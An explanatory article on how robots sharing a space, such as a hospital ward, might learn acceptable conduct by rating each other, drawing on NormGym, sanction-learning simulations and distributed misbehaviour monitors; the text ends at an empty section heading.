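# Learning norms of acceptable robot behaviour from peer evaluation

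## How robots would learn conduct from each other's ratings

Robots that share a space could learn which conduct is acceptable there by evaluating each other. Each robot would watch the others, record a judgement of what it sees, and send it across a network. A body outside the group would check the judgements and decide whether to change the robots' common standard of conduct. The idea draws on robotics, research into groups of interacting software agents, and accounts of how human communities keep order. Researchers have tried several of its parts, mostly in simulation, but the complete arrangement is still a proposal.

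A hospital is a natural place to picture robots rating each other's conduct. Georgadarellis et al. (2026) find that robots in nursing currently suit auxiliary and background jobs best, and that their wider use in patient care will depend partly on whether different systems can work together. Fetching and carrying is one such background job, and it puts robots in corridors with sick people.

### One pass in a corridor

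Suppose that three delivery robots use the same ward corridor. One carries medicines, one linen and one meals, and each comes from a different maker. All three follow the same standard when they pass a person: leave at least 50 centimetres. Nobody chose that figure with a walking frame in mind. (The case and its numbers are an illustration, not a record of a real ward.)

One morning the medicine robot overtakes a patient walking with a frame. It leaves 55 centimetres and does not slow down. The patient stops, pulls the frame towards the wall and waits until the robot has gone. Nothing went wrong by the fleet's standard, but a nurse would probably say that the robot passed too close.

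Two other robots saw it. The linen robot, a few metres behind with a clear view, recorded the gap, the speed and the patient's halt, and marked the pass as unacceptable. The meal robot was coming the other way, and a parked bed hid the patient from its cameras. It recorded a pass at about the permitted distance and marked it as acceptable, with low confidence. Each record is a *rating*, one robot's judgement of a single act by another robot or, in some designs, of that robot's general conduct. In *peer evaluation*, robots of equal standing judge one another's conduct.

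The linen robot then sends its rating to the robots in radio range, which pass it on until it reaches the *central evaluator*, a body or program outside the group of peers that checks ratings, decides cases or approves what the robots learn. On this ward it might be a program that the hospital runs, with a nurse and a safety engineer who review the hard cases. The evaluator has the medicine robot's own log, footage from a ceiling camera and ratings of earlier passes, none of which the linen robot had. It confirms the distance and that the patient stopped. It gives the meal robot's rating little weight because that robot could not see the patient.

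One event probably wouldn't change the standard, because the patient may have stopped to rest. But suppose the evaluator checks the records and finds the same halt in 20 of the last 25 close passes of people with walking frames, and hardly ever when the gap was over 80 centimetres. It then has grounds to approve a new standard of 80 centimetres for people with walking frames and 50 for everyone else. All three robots load it, including the meal robot, which never encountered the problem. If the records show no such pattern, the old standard stays and the linen robot's rating remains on file.

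### What counts as a norm

Here, a *norm* is a standard of acceptable behaviour that a group shares and upholds through its reactions. A *sanction* is a reaction that marks or penalises a breach. A nurse's sharp word is one example, and among robots a sanction could be a warning signal, a low rating, or exclusion from the corridor during visiting hours.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, a simulated test of whether a newcomer can pick up a community's norms, turn this kind of definition into a formula. For every move an agent makes, the hidden norm gives a value of 1 if the community permits the move and 0 if it does not. The sanction is 1 minus that value, so it appears only when the agent breaks the norm. The newcomer's reward at each step is then:

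reward = task reward − λ × sanction

where λ is a positive number that fixes how much a sanction hurts. The norm enters only through the last term. A forbidden move still works: the agent gets where it was going, and the sanction follows.

Norms are distinct from physical limits, which determine what moves are possible, and from task goals, which determine what moves are worth making. A robot 65 centimetres wide in a hallway 1.6 metres wide leaves a person 95 centimetres at best, so no robot could meet a one-metre standard there, however many robots favoured it. The medicine robot's goal was to reach a bedside on time, and it passed at 55 centimetres because that was possible and served the goal. Neither fact bears on whether the ward finds the pass acceptable.

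Unlike norms learned from ratings, a written safety rule applies from the day someone installs it, whether or not any robot reacts to a breach. Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare* (2020), a set of slides on software that lets separate robot fleets share a building, gives an example: on a fire alarm or a "code blue" (a call for a medical emergency), the robots typically find a nearby parking spot. Such a rule would also be a poor one to learn from ratings, because fire alarms are rare and would produce few ratings, and a robot that learned the wrong lesson could block an exit.

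Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, count a behaviour as a norm only if enough members of a community demand it of each other and enough of them do it, a condition that the reward formula leaves out. Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anyone else, whereas queueing for the coffee is a norm. They describe each norm by its community, its context, the action, the force of the demand (from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription) and how far people comply. In the corridor, the community is the ward, the context is a patient with a frame, and the action is passing within 80 centimetres, with a force of perhaps −0.6. Written this way, the evaluator's decision looks more modest than "robots should keep further away", because it added a context to the norm.

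### Why learn from peers at all

A robot would have many expectations to learn. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday settings, such as a library and a beach, and asked them to type what one should do or may not do there. They took the ten most widely shared prescriptions for each of eight settings, and 70 of those 80 prescriptions appeared in only one setting. Prohibitions were less specific to one setting, though 37 of 80 were unique. A library and a beach differ far more than two hospital wards do, so these figures probably overstate how much a delivery robot would have to relearn between wards.

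Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, found that units in a single hospital responded differently to the same behaviour from an autonomous delivery robot. Post-partum units worked the robot into their routine, while staff in medical units resisted it. The medical units had little tolerance for interruptions, and traffic and clutter kept blocking the robot's path.

Much of this is also unwritten. Li and colleagues open with the example of a new employee at a care home, who has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents and when it is all right to change the television channel. The employee learns by watching, making small mistakes and noticing how people look at them. The expectations may also be different the next year.

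Breaches also have to be noticed. A hospital can put cameras in its corridors, but a person or a system would then have to interpret every pass, all night. In *Towards a Society of Robots* (2010), Bicchi, Fagiolini and Pallottino argued for keeping central authority to the necessary minimum, since robots would come and go and nobody could fix their number beforehand. The robots are already in the corridors, so they could watch for breaches themselves.

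### The two simpler options

For a lot of conduct, it is better to write the rules in advance, because people can read a rule and test it before any robot moves. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind on a physical delivery robot in a mock-up of a residential hallway. Engineers designed the rule by hand, and the robot learned no part of it. When a person approached, the robot moved from the centre to the side while still eight metres away. The distance was chosen after a pilot with ten people, who found six metres uncomfortably close and, in some cases, ten metres confusing. In the main study, 42 company employees walked past the robot and rated the early move as safer and smoother than holding course, slowing down or stopping near the person.

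Hospital staff also ask for written rules. Tampere University's *Navigating Future Hospital Logistics* reports that staff who met a delivery robot at Tays hospital in Finland wanted clearer turning signals and established traffic rules for corridors shared by people and robots. Robohub's *RoMi-H* (2021) argues that robots from different makers need conventions too, just as cars on a public road need them to avoid chaos. Anyone who proposes that robots learn how to take turns at a lift should explain why a schedule is not enough.

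Passing distance is harder, and the hallway study suggests why. At blind corners, moving early had no clear advantage, and people wanted different things. Some liked a visible sign that the robot had noticed them, while others preferred that it do nothing special. The robot moved to the left because that is the custom in Japan. The participants were all in their twenties to fifties, and Shiba and colleagues list elderly people and people with disabilities among the groups future studies should include. Even this careful study therefore gives no passing distance for the patient with the walking frame. The hospital could commission another study, and then one for each ward, but manufacturers are unlikely to do this for it. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) points out that manufacturers do not usually design a robot for one particular institution, and that building one around that institution's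 norms would make little economic sense.

The other option is for robots to learn from people instead of from each other's ratings. Malle and colleagues propose this for a nurse-assistant robot. The designers first collect a starting set of norms from the community. The robot then proposes a plan for a task such as taking medication to a patient's room, and human teachers from the same community correct it, at first in text and later in virtual reality. A teacher can tell the robot that it has mistaken the context, that it is missing a norm, or that it has two norms in the wrong order of importance. Malle and colleagues had not yet run a full test when they published.

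This approach is attractive mainly because the standard comes from the people who have to live with it. But they would have to spend time on staged scenes, and nurses have little time to spare. Robots may have the most trouble learning prohibitions, such as "don't crowd someone with a walking frame". In the survey, people came up with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per setting. Malle and colleagues expect the game to help with this, because a robot can blunder in a virtual ward without hurting anyone and the teacher can then object. That seems right, but only for blunders the designers thought to stage.

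Robots that rate one another would catch unstaged events, but they would have no knowledge of patients beyond what people gave them. The linen robot marked the pass as unacceptable because someone had given it reason to treat a patient's sudden halt as a bad sign. Peer learning applies a small amount of human judgement to a very large number of events. If the robots treat the wrong things as bad signs, the network will spread the mistake just as efficiently.

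### Where the idea comes from

The idea that robots could learn conduct from each other's ratings comes partly from research on multi-agent systems, in which many software agents interact. Some researchers in that field write norms as obligations and prohibitions in formal logic. Others study how norms can emerge without anyone writing them. Sen and Airiau studied emergence through social learning, and Yu and colleagues studied it in networks of agents in 2013. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (2018) draws on both works. Research on robots followed around 2010, with the "society of robots" of Bicchi and colleagues and then *Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Societies of Robots* (2011), in which robots check whether their neighbours follow common rules set by engineers and combine their views. In 2018 Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, in *Towards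 Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, proposed that agents could learn the standard itself, starting from human examples and then continuing to learn from peers they trust. Well-behaved groups produce few sanctions to learn from, so *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) has a newcomer study what compliant agents avoid.

### What researchers have tried so far

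The closest work to peer evaluation on physical robots is about detecting faults. Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019), in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, had seven mobile robots watch each other during three standard group tasks, and the robots reliably detected hardware faults in one another. The method looks for outliers, so it can catch a robot with a broken wheel but might miss one that crowds patients, because every other robot on the ward may do the same. Other experiments, with up to 24 physical robots, used a token scheme to strip unreliable members of their influence, but the task was to pool sensor readings and didn't involve social conduct.

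So far, robots have judged each other's conduct against rules only in simulation. Bicchi and colleagues showed that simulated cars could jointly identify a rule-breaker that none of them could identify alone. Their method assumes that every car reports honestly.

Learning an unknown norm from sanctions is also at the simulation stage, and it is difficult. In *NormGym*, the newcomer is a language model that moves around a small grid world among 6 to 10 agents, under one of 50 deliberately arbitrary norms. The strongest model that Li and colleagues tested finished its task without breaching the norm in 55.3% of test episodes. Newer models may do better, but they would still be learning from perfect sanctions, which the simulator computes from the true norm and immediately shows to every agent. In the corridor, the linen robot has a good view but a bed is in the meal robot's way, and there is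 no simulator to compute the right answer.

The trust-based learning that Shaw and colleagues describe has not got even that far, since building the multi-agent system is the last item on their list of next steps. The final step in the corridor example, in which a central evaluator uses many robots' ratings to set a new passing distance for the whole fleet, is also only a proposal.

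## What it takes to learn a norm and not just a habit

To rate another robot's conduct usefully, a robot needs some grasp of what the people and robots around it would object to. Watching what they usually do is easier and often gives the same answer. But it gives the wrong answer when a group does something regularly for reasons unrelated to what is acceptable, and a robot that learns this way picks up bad habits, including cheating, as readily as good ones.

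### Everyone keeps left

Suppose a fourth robot joins the ward to carry laboratory samples. For a week it watches the medicine, linen and meal robots make a thousand trips, and on every trip they stay close to the left-hand wall, as seen from the lifts. They do this because the charger is on that wall and they recharge as they pass. Nobody on the ward minds which side a robot uses.

A newcomer that copies the majority will also keep left, which does no harm at first. But if someone parks a bed against the left wall, the sample robot waits behind it with urgent blood samples even though the right side is free. And if the linen robot goes right with a full battery, the sample robot rates the trip as unacceptable.

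Watching more trips on the left won't help. "Robots here find it convenient to keep left" and "robots here must keep left" both predict a thousand trips on the left, so those trips favour neither explanation. The useful evidence is what happens when a robot goes right. Say the newcomer starts by treating the two explanations as equally likely. If keeping left were a norm, a trip on the right would draw a warning or a low rating four times in five. If it were only a habit, the trip would draw no reaction. After one trip on the right that nobody sanctions:

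odds of a norm = 1 × (chance of no sanction under a norm ÷ chance of no sanction under a habit) = 0.2 ÷ 1, or 1 to 5

After three such trips the odds are 1 to 125. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that each time somebody was there to see.)

A firm habit is awkward to test because it produces no trips on the right. The newcomer could check whether the others drift across when the charger is out of order, or it could try the right side itself one night when the corridor is empty. That trial would carry little risk, but testing whether 55 centimetres is too close to a walking frame means crowding a patient.

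A habit can also become a norm by accident. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human enforcement probably comes from a very simple process in which people feel good watching familiar behaviour and bad watching unfamiliar behaviour, and are friendly or unfriendly accordingly. A rating program that marks down unusual behaviour would have much the same effect. The first robot to go right would get low ratings, the others would learn to avoid such ratings, and the ward would have a real keep-left norm that no person had asked for.

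### Fifty norms that nobody could know in advance

*Normative competence* is the ability to infer a group's norms from its members' behaviour and sanctions, and to act on them. Li and colleagues built *NormGym* to measure it. They made the hidden norms arbitrary because a language model has already read a great deal about familiar norms. If the norm were "be quiet in the library", a good score might only show that the model remembered it.

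The 50 norms fall into four families. The table gives scores for tests in the café where the newcomer had learned the norm.

| Family | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | 12 | Leave only through the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% |
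| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom one, blue by the right one | 30.3% | 48.5% |
| All | 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% |

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café among scripted agents. Most of them obey the norm, but one ignores it when planning its routes, so that the newcomer can see breaches. When an agent breaches the norm, a red cross appears on it for one step. At each step the newcomer chooses a move and records its best guess at the norm, with a numerical confidence rating. Reaching a goal earns 10 points and a breach loses 20, so one breach cancels the reward for both of the newcomer's goals.

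After the 200 steps the guess is final, and the tests begin. For each norm, the newcomer gets three episodes in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in a layout it has never seen, such as a hospital or a post office. Li and colleagues arranged every episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. To succeed, the newcomer has to reach both goals without ever breaking the norm.

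Opus 5 scored 95.7% when only its goals counted, so getting around was not the difficulty. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the norm in words, its score rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not having worked the norm out. What the models did learn carried over fairly well to unseen layouts, where Opus 5 scored 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0% in the café, and none of the four small open models scored above 3.3%.

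The human figure of 88.0% counts only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether people could solve the tasks at all, and the best performances are enough to show that. The average person's score could be a good deal lower, so the gap between 55.3% and 88.0% doesn't measure how far the models are behind people.

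Plain trial and error failed in a different way. Li and colleagues also trained a separate small neural network from scratch for each norm, for a million steps each. Without penalties, the simpler of two designs reached all its goals in the café but broke the norm in nearly every episode. With penalties for breaches and collisions, it waited on more than half of its steps, and in about a fifth of the episodes it did nothing but wait. Its score for reaching goals dropped to 10.7%, while its score for reaching them without a breach rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%. A robot that does nothing also avoids sanctions, so a fleet that counts only sanctions would reward the wrong behaviour.

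### Learning mostly from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score each written guess against the true norm, and human raters mostly agreed with its scores. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off short of the right answer. These models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties, so they still had evidence to learn from.

Guesses improved most after the model's own violations, less after another agent's violations, and hardly at all after other agents' compliant behaviour.

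The agents wear coloured shirts, and some norms depend on the colour. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol had settled on the idea that agents must not move within a distance of six from anyone in another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves in front of it, and none drew a penalty. The simulator penalises every breach, so any one of those moves refuted the idea. In the charger case, this would be like watching 173 trips on the right that nobody minded and still believing in a keep-left norm. The model dropped the idea at step 96, when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

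The way the test stores memories may explain some of this. The newcomer's memory lists, in text, the recent steps at which it was penalised and up to five older ones. Another agent's penalty appears only as a red cross in the current picture and is gone at the next step. A version of the test that logged every agent's penalties in text would be worth running. The difference in memory explains the 173 moves less well, though, because the model could see each one happen with no cross beside it. The human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

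This is a serious weakness in a scheme built on watching peers, because one robot's mistake should teach the rest. If robots learned the way these models did, each would probably have to upset a patient itself before it learned. They would learn almost nothing from ordinary, acceptable traffic, which is most of what their cameras record.

The corridor scheme partly avoids this problem because the central evaluator gives the fleet an explicit standard, and GPT-5.6 Sol did well once it had the norm in words. The evaluator doesn't have to be a language model. A simple program that kept a table of every pass and every reaction would have ruled out the distance-of-six idea almost at once. But the evaluator still relies on the robots to rate what they witness, and a robot with a wrong idea of the norm will send in wrong ratings.

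Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family. The untrained model scored 0.0%. The best version, trained both to choose permitted moves and to judge other agents' moves, scored 13.7%. Another version, trained only to judge, improved from 53.4% to 79.9% on a judging test where guessing gives 50%, but still scored 0.0% when it had to find out a norm and follow it. So a robot might learn to judge others passably without behaving any better itself. Even after training, the models barely revised their guesses when they saw what others did. A larger model might respond better to the same training, but nobody has yet reported trying this.

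### Copying the quirks along with the norm

A newcomer could also do well in *NormGym* by imitating everyone else, without knowing what they would object to. To check for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the background agents an extra habit that never drew a sanction. In some episodes they all left by the same door, and in others they paused after every move. This test closely resembles the charger case. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms but did worse on the two that forbid a particular door. For one of these, it took the pauses as a sign of queueing and right of way and missed the rule about the door.

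That is a fairly good result for the model, although the test used only norms that it had already mastered. But of the separate rules that Opus 5 wrote down in its final guesses across all 50 norms, 43% were additions that the true norm neither stated nor implied. In one case it described the shape of a queue correctly, then added an exit route and some no-go areas that nobody enforced. Opus 5 still had the best overall score, so the extra rules can't have hurt its own conduct very much. They would do more harm if the model were rating other robots, because each one would give it a reason to mark down a robot that did nothing wrong.

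Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found much more copying in a text-based setting. Two established agents discuss hard exam questions with a newcomer. The established agents share a hidden norm, one of 48, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing the made-up word "velmish" in place of "a". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, they answer "No response." and withhold their reasoning, so the newcomer loses marks. This silence is closer than a red cross to how people often sanction each other, and it gives no hint of which rule the newcomer broke.

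A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the norm, even when it ran on a strong model such as Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's message to suit the community before it is sent. Of the several designs they tried, the one that did best on average shows a language model some past conversations and asks it to edit the message to match, without ever stating a rule. All the designs had uneven results across norms. The success rate was about 61% for norms that call for a small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, but only 17% for norms that call for an exact count of something.

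The established agents then got some personal quirks that nobody enforced. One might add a star to its messages, for example, while another kept using the word "side". The rewriting components copied these as well, and the better a component followed the norm, the more quirks it tended to copy. One component correctly identified the lightning bolt as required, but it also required a star, "side" and "velmish". Designs that took into account which messages had drawn sanctions copied the quirks somewhat less.

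In another test, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, so that copying them would use up much of the limit. Accuracy and norm-following both fell in nearly every combination of model and design, and by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, which had been the strongest model in the rewriting role. A learner that understood what the silence was for would have dropped the sonnet and kept the emoji. Young children also copy pointless actions, apparently because they take them for norms, but research that Wynn and colleagues cite found that preschoolers copy fewer of them when copying has a drawback.

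GPT-5.6 Sol mostly ignored the extra habits while these components didn't, probably partly because most of the models in the debates were much smaller. The sanctions in the debates were also harder to interpret. A red cross marks one agent for one move, whereas silence follows a whole message with dozens of features, any of which might be the offence. A bare low rating in the corridor would include the robot and the time but no reason. The linen robot's record of the gap, the speed and the patient's halt would give a learner much more information.

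### Earlier agents that learned from sanctions

Some years before these tests, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that do learn from what happens to others. The agents were neural networks that learned simple video games from scratch, and they could sanction one another by firing a beam. Whenever one agent had another in range, the system recorded whether it fired, counting firing as disapproval and holding fire as approval. The agents therefore learned from every act that passed without a sanction, the same evidence that the language models in *NormGym* neglected.

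All the agents could read the whole record. For self-driving cars, Vinitsky and colleagues imagined a shared database, fed by dashboard cameras and microphones, in which a honk counts as a sanction. Human drivers could contribute by honking, just as the cars could.

Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability p that the group would punish the agent in view. It then receives a bonus or a penalty on top of its reward from the game:

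- +α if it punishes when p is at least 0.5
- −β if it punishes when p is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not punish

In the main experiments β was twice α, so the penalty for punishing out of line with the group was larger than the reward for punishing in line with it. Agents therefore tend to punish conduct the group already punishes, and other agents learn to avoid that conduct. The formula does not take into account whether the conduct is good or bad.

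In one game, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if they all plant the same one. But half of the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more reward in total, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Sometimes the colour was blue, which no agent preferred to red or green. If the agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved, and the group kept planting it. The keep-left norm that no person had asked for could arise in much the same way.

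In the same experiments, groups whose agents could learn only from sanctions they had observed themselves did better than groups without a classifier but worse than groups with the full public record. This is some support for pooling ratings across a robot fleet. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifiers from learning after a while, because otherwise the group's earnings rose sharply early on and then fell. They couldn't establish the cause. One possibility is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, no new examples of it arrive, and the classifier forgets that the group objected to it. Robots on a well-behaved ward could lose a norm this way after a few months without violations, which is a good reason to keep old ratings and go on training with them.

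The agents had one large advantage over robots. They changed colour according to what they had last planted or eaten, so a single picture was enough to show which of them had been shirking. A robot's appearance does not show whether it has just crowded a patient.

### Practice on pointless rules

The idea of testing agents on arbitrary norms comes from research on why human groups have so many of them. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules, which directly affect people's welfare, from "silly rules", such as what colour to wear to a funeral, which don't. It argues that silly rules can make a group more robust, partly because they give members more chances to see whether the group enforces its rules.

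Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, asked whether such rules also help agents learn. Groups of eight agents gathered berries of 24 colours in a simulated field. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later and then cut the value of each further berry from 4 points to 1. With such a long delay, groups without a rule never learned to avoid the poison.

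Other groups had a taboo on the poisonous berry. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and whoever punished it gained a net 15 points, while the offender lost 35. An agent that punished an innocent one lost 20. The agents first became good at punishing and only afterwards learned to avoid the berry. A third set of groups had the same taboo and a second one on a harmless berry.

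The groups with the pointless extra taboo spent less time poisoned. They were also more consistent in whom they punished, whereas some groups with only the useful taboo went back to punishing agents that had done nothing. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, attribute the benefit to practice, because enforcing a rule is a skill and a second rule gives agents more chances to use it. However, the groups with two taboos were ahead in total earnings only in the middle of the learning period, because punishment uses up points and the second taboo didn't protect anyone from harm.

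These agents also had less to learn than a newcomer in *NormGym*. The simulation specified which berries were taboo and marked offenders with a colour, so the agents had to learn to punish and comply, but they did not have to infer the norm from other agents' reactions.

Practice at rating could still matter on a ward, where serious breaches should be rare and robots would seldom see one. The robots could practise on recordings of real passes that nurses have already judged. In principle a hospital could instead add a trivial rule that robots often break, such as stopping at a painted line, and let them rate each other on it, but this would probably cost more and irritate the staff more.

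## Watching another robot with a partial view

A robot can misjudge a peer even when it knows the rule and measures the peer's movements correctly, because whether a movement is acceptable often depends on something only the peer could see. On the ward, the meal robot recorded the medicine robot's path well enough, but the parked bed blocked its view of the patient the medicine robot passed too closely.

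A hidden object can also excuse a robot's behaviour. Suppose the medicine robot stops in the middle of the corridor and blocks the linen robot behind it. The medicine robot may have broken down, or a child may have stepped out of a doorway that the linen robot can't see into.

Bicchi and colleagues designed a way to judge cases like this for simulated cars on an automated highway. It lets a watching car withhold judgement until it has enough evidence.

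### Traffic rules that a program can check

The cars drive on the right, and each is always in one of four manoeuvres. FAST means accelerating up to the car's maximum speed, SLOW means braking, and LEFT and RIGHT mean moving over by one lane. If a slower car is in front, a car in FAST changes to LEFT if the left lane is free and to SLOW if it is occupied. It must move back to the right when the lane there is free.

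Bicchi and colleagues write these rules as a *hybrid automaton*, a description that joins a set of discrete states (here the manoeuvres) to equations for continuous motion. It has four parts:

- events = d(own position and speed, nearby cars)
- next manoeuvre = δ(current manoeuvre, events)
- controls = g(own position and speed, current manoeuvre)
- motion = f(own position and speed, controls)

An event is a yes-or-no fact such as "the lane ahead is occupied". The function δ encodes the highway code, and f describes the physics of the car. Each car has to check only a few nearby cars, so the rules stay the same size even with hundreds of cars on the road.

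A ward could write some of its norms this way. "Leave 80 centimetres for a person with a walking frame" needs an event (a person with a frame is ahead) and a manoeuvre (pass wide). "Don't hurry someone who looks unsteady" has the same form, but someone would have to build a reliable detector for unsteadiness.

### Three possible verdicts

In the main example, a car drives fast in the second lane when it should have moved over, because the lane on its right is free. Three other cars are watching, and each can see only part of that right-hand lane. A vehicle in the hidden part would be a good reason for the car to stay in the second lane. The car might also be behaving as if a vehicle were there when the lane is empty.

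Each watching car runs a *local monitor*, a program that judges a neighbour from what one car can see. It works in three steps:

1. It predicts every path that the rules allow. The monitor has a copy of the rules and of the neighbour's equations of motion, and it starts by treating all four manoeuvres as possible. It then rules out only what the visible traffic excludes. "The right lane is occupied" remains possible unless the monitor can see the whole of the relevant stretch and it is empty. "The right lane is free" remains possible unless the monitor can see a car there.
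2. It compares these predictions with the path it measures, and keeps those that stay within a set tolerance of the real path for the whole observation period.
3. It gives a verdict. If no prediction fits, the neighbour is uncooperative. If exactly one fits and it doesn't depend on anything hidden, the neighbour is cooperative. In all other cases the verdict is uncertain.

All three monitors rate the car in the second lane "uncertain". Each also records that the car would be in the right only if another vehicle were in the stretch that monitor can't see.

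A monitor can use the same reasoning to find hidden traffic. In another simulation, one car saw a neighbour slow down and correctly inferred that there was a vehicle it couldn't see. But this works only if the neighbour is following the rules. If a faulty car braked for no reason, the monitor would infer a vehicle that wasn't there.

The tolerance is a compromise. *Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Societies of Robots* works through the case of a warehouse forklift whose acceleration someone has cut by a fraction α. Over a short observation period T, its speed falls behind that of a correct forklift by about:

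μ × (top speed − current speed) × T × α

where μ sets how strongly a normal forklift accelerates. Say μ is 0.1 per second, T is one second and the forklift is 2 metres per second below its top speed. The difference is then 0.2 × α metres per second, so a monitor with a tolerance of 0.05 would miss any cut smaller than a quarter. (The numbers are invented.) A much larger cut makes the forklift look as if it is braking for a hidden neighbour, which leads to "uncertain". The tolerance can't be smaller than the sensor error, or the monitor would accuse forklifts that had done nothing wrong.

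Failing to notice that a forklift is slightly slow does little harm. Passing distances are a harder problem, because a camera accurate to 10 centimetres can't distinguish 75 centimetres from 80. A robot could pass a little too close every time and never get a bad verdict.

### Combining what several robots saw

Neighbours can often settle an uncertain case by sharing their maps. Suppose the stretch beside the suspect car is 30 metres long. One observer sees that the rear 12 metres are empty, and another sees that the front 10 metres are. A vehicle that would excuse the car's behaviour could then be only in the 8 metres between. If a third observer sees that those are empty too, there is no such vehicle, and the verdict changes from uncertain to uncooperative.

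The cars take the intersection of their maps, keeping only the possibilities that every map allows. Bicchi and colleagues simulated this with four cars watching a fifth that wrongly stayed in the second lane, a breach that none of the four could detect alone. The four were linked in a chain, 05–02–03–04, and in each round every car merged its map with those of its immediate neighbours. Cars 02 and 03 detected the breach after two rounds, and all four had done so after three. Maps travel one link per round, and the middle cars are at most two links from any other car, while the end cars are three links apart.

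More generally, if the network is connected and the cars exchange correct information, they all arrive at the map that a central observer would get by merging every local map. Changing the order of merging or receiving the same map twice doesn't affect the result. A report that reaches a car by two routes therefore counts only once, whereas a simple tally of complaints might count it twice.

However, if one observer's camera misses a vehicle that is there, intersection may exclude that vehicle from the merged map, and a car that followed the norms may be judged to have broken them. Three other observers with accurate but partial views can't correct this, because merging never restores a possibility that one observer has ruled out.

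The useful idea for the ward is to share what each robot saw before anyone judges the behaviour. By the monitor's standards, the meal robot should have returned "uncertain" for the pass in the corridor, because its verdict depended on the space behind the bed, which it could not see. The linen robot's map would have shown a patient there.

### When the rule is unknown too

The most important limit is that the monitor needs the rules in advance, so it can detect breaches of a norm but can't discover the norm itself. It would still be useful after learning, because a program can generate the monitor automatically from the rules and the robots' dynamics. Once a central evaluator had approved 80 centimetres for people with walking frames, every robot could get a monitor for the new standard.

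While the robots are still learning, each observer has to work out both the rule and whether a vehicle is hidden from it. If a car doesn't move over, that is evidence of a hidden vehicle to an observer that knows the rule, and evidence that the rule allows cars to stay in the second lane to one that knows no vehicle is hidden. An observer that knows neither can explain almost any behaviour by changing its assumption about one or the other. Merging helps because the robots can agree on what they saw directly without agreeing on a rule, but they would have to leave out anything they had inferred by assuming that others were following one.

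The method can also choose between sets of rules if someone lists the candidates. In *Decentralized Classification in Societies of Autonomous and Heterogenous Robots*, Martini, Fagiolini and colleagues run a separate predictor for each set and discard the sets whose predictions don't fit the observed behaviour. Bicchi and colleagues describe a simulated highway where some cars follow right-hand rules, others follow left-hand rules, and emergency vehicles may overtake on either side. When an emergency vehicle pulls out to the left, the watching cars can exclude the left-hand rules. When it later overtakes on the right, a car with a good view can exclude the right-hand rules too. Another car, with a poorer view, can't exclude that the vehicle follows rules nobody has listed.

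Martini and colleagues consider the task very difficult when the rules are not known beforehand. *Behavior Classification, Security, and Consensus in Societies of Robots* (Martini, 2012) later studied how to identify logical rules step by step.

Even a perfect method of this kind would identify only the rule that fits a robot's behaviour. On the ward, it would report a keep-left rule, even though keeping left there is only a habit.

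### Different is not the same as dangerous

Bicchi and colleagues warn that a robot should not treat another as a malicious intruder just because it behaves differently, as long as the behaviour poses no threat. They argue that over-cautious security can make the whole system stiff and ineffective. This matters in a building with robots from several makers.

But their monitor can't apply the warning by itself, because they define misbehaviour as motion that doesn't fit the rules, and the monitor doesn't measure danger. Sorting robots by the rules they follow helps with known exceptions such as emergency vehicles, but it doesn't separate harmless behaviour from harmful behaviour. A car that perfectly follows left-hand rules on a right-hand highway would be easy to classify and extremely dangerous. A new hospital robot that stops whenever it meets a person might match no rule on the list, yet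 it would usually cause nothing worse than a queue.

A rating should therefore record separately whether the behaviour was unfamiliar and whether it caused harm, such as making a patient stop or blocking a trolley. If robots report only that a peer departed from the expected path, the evaluator will receive many complaints about newcomers.

### Robots that copy each other by sight

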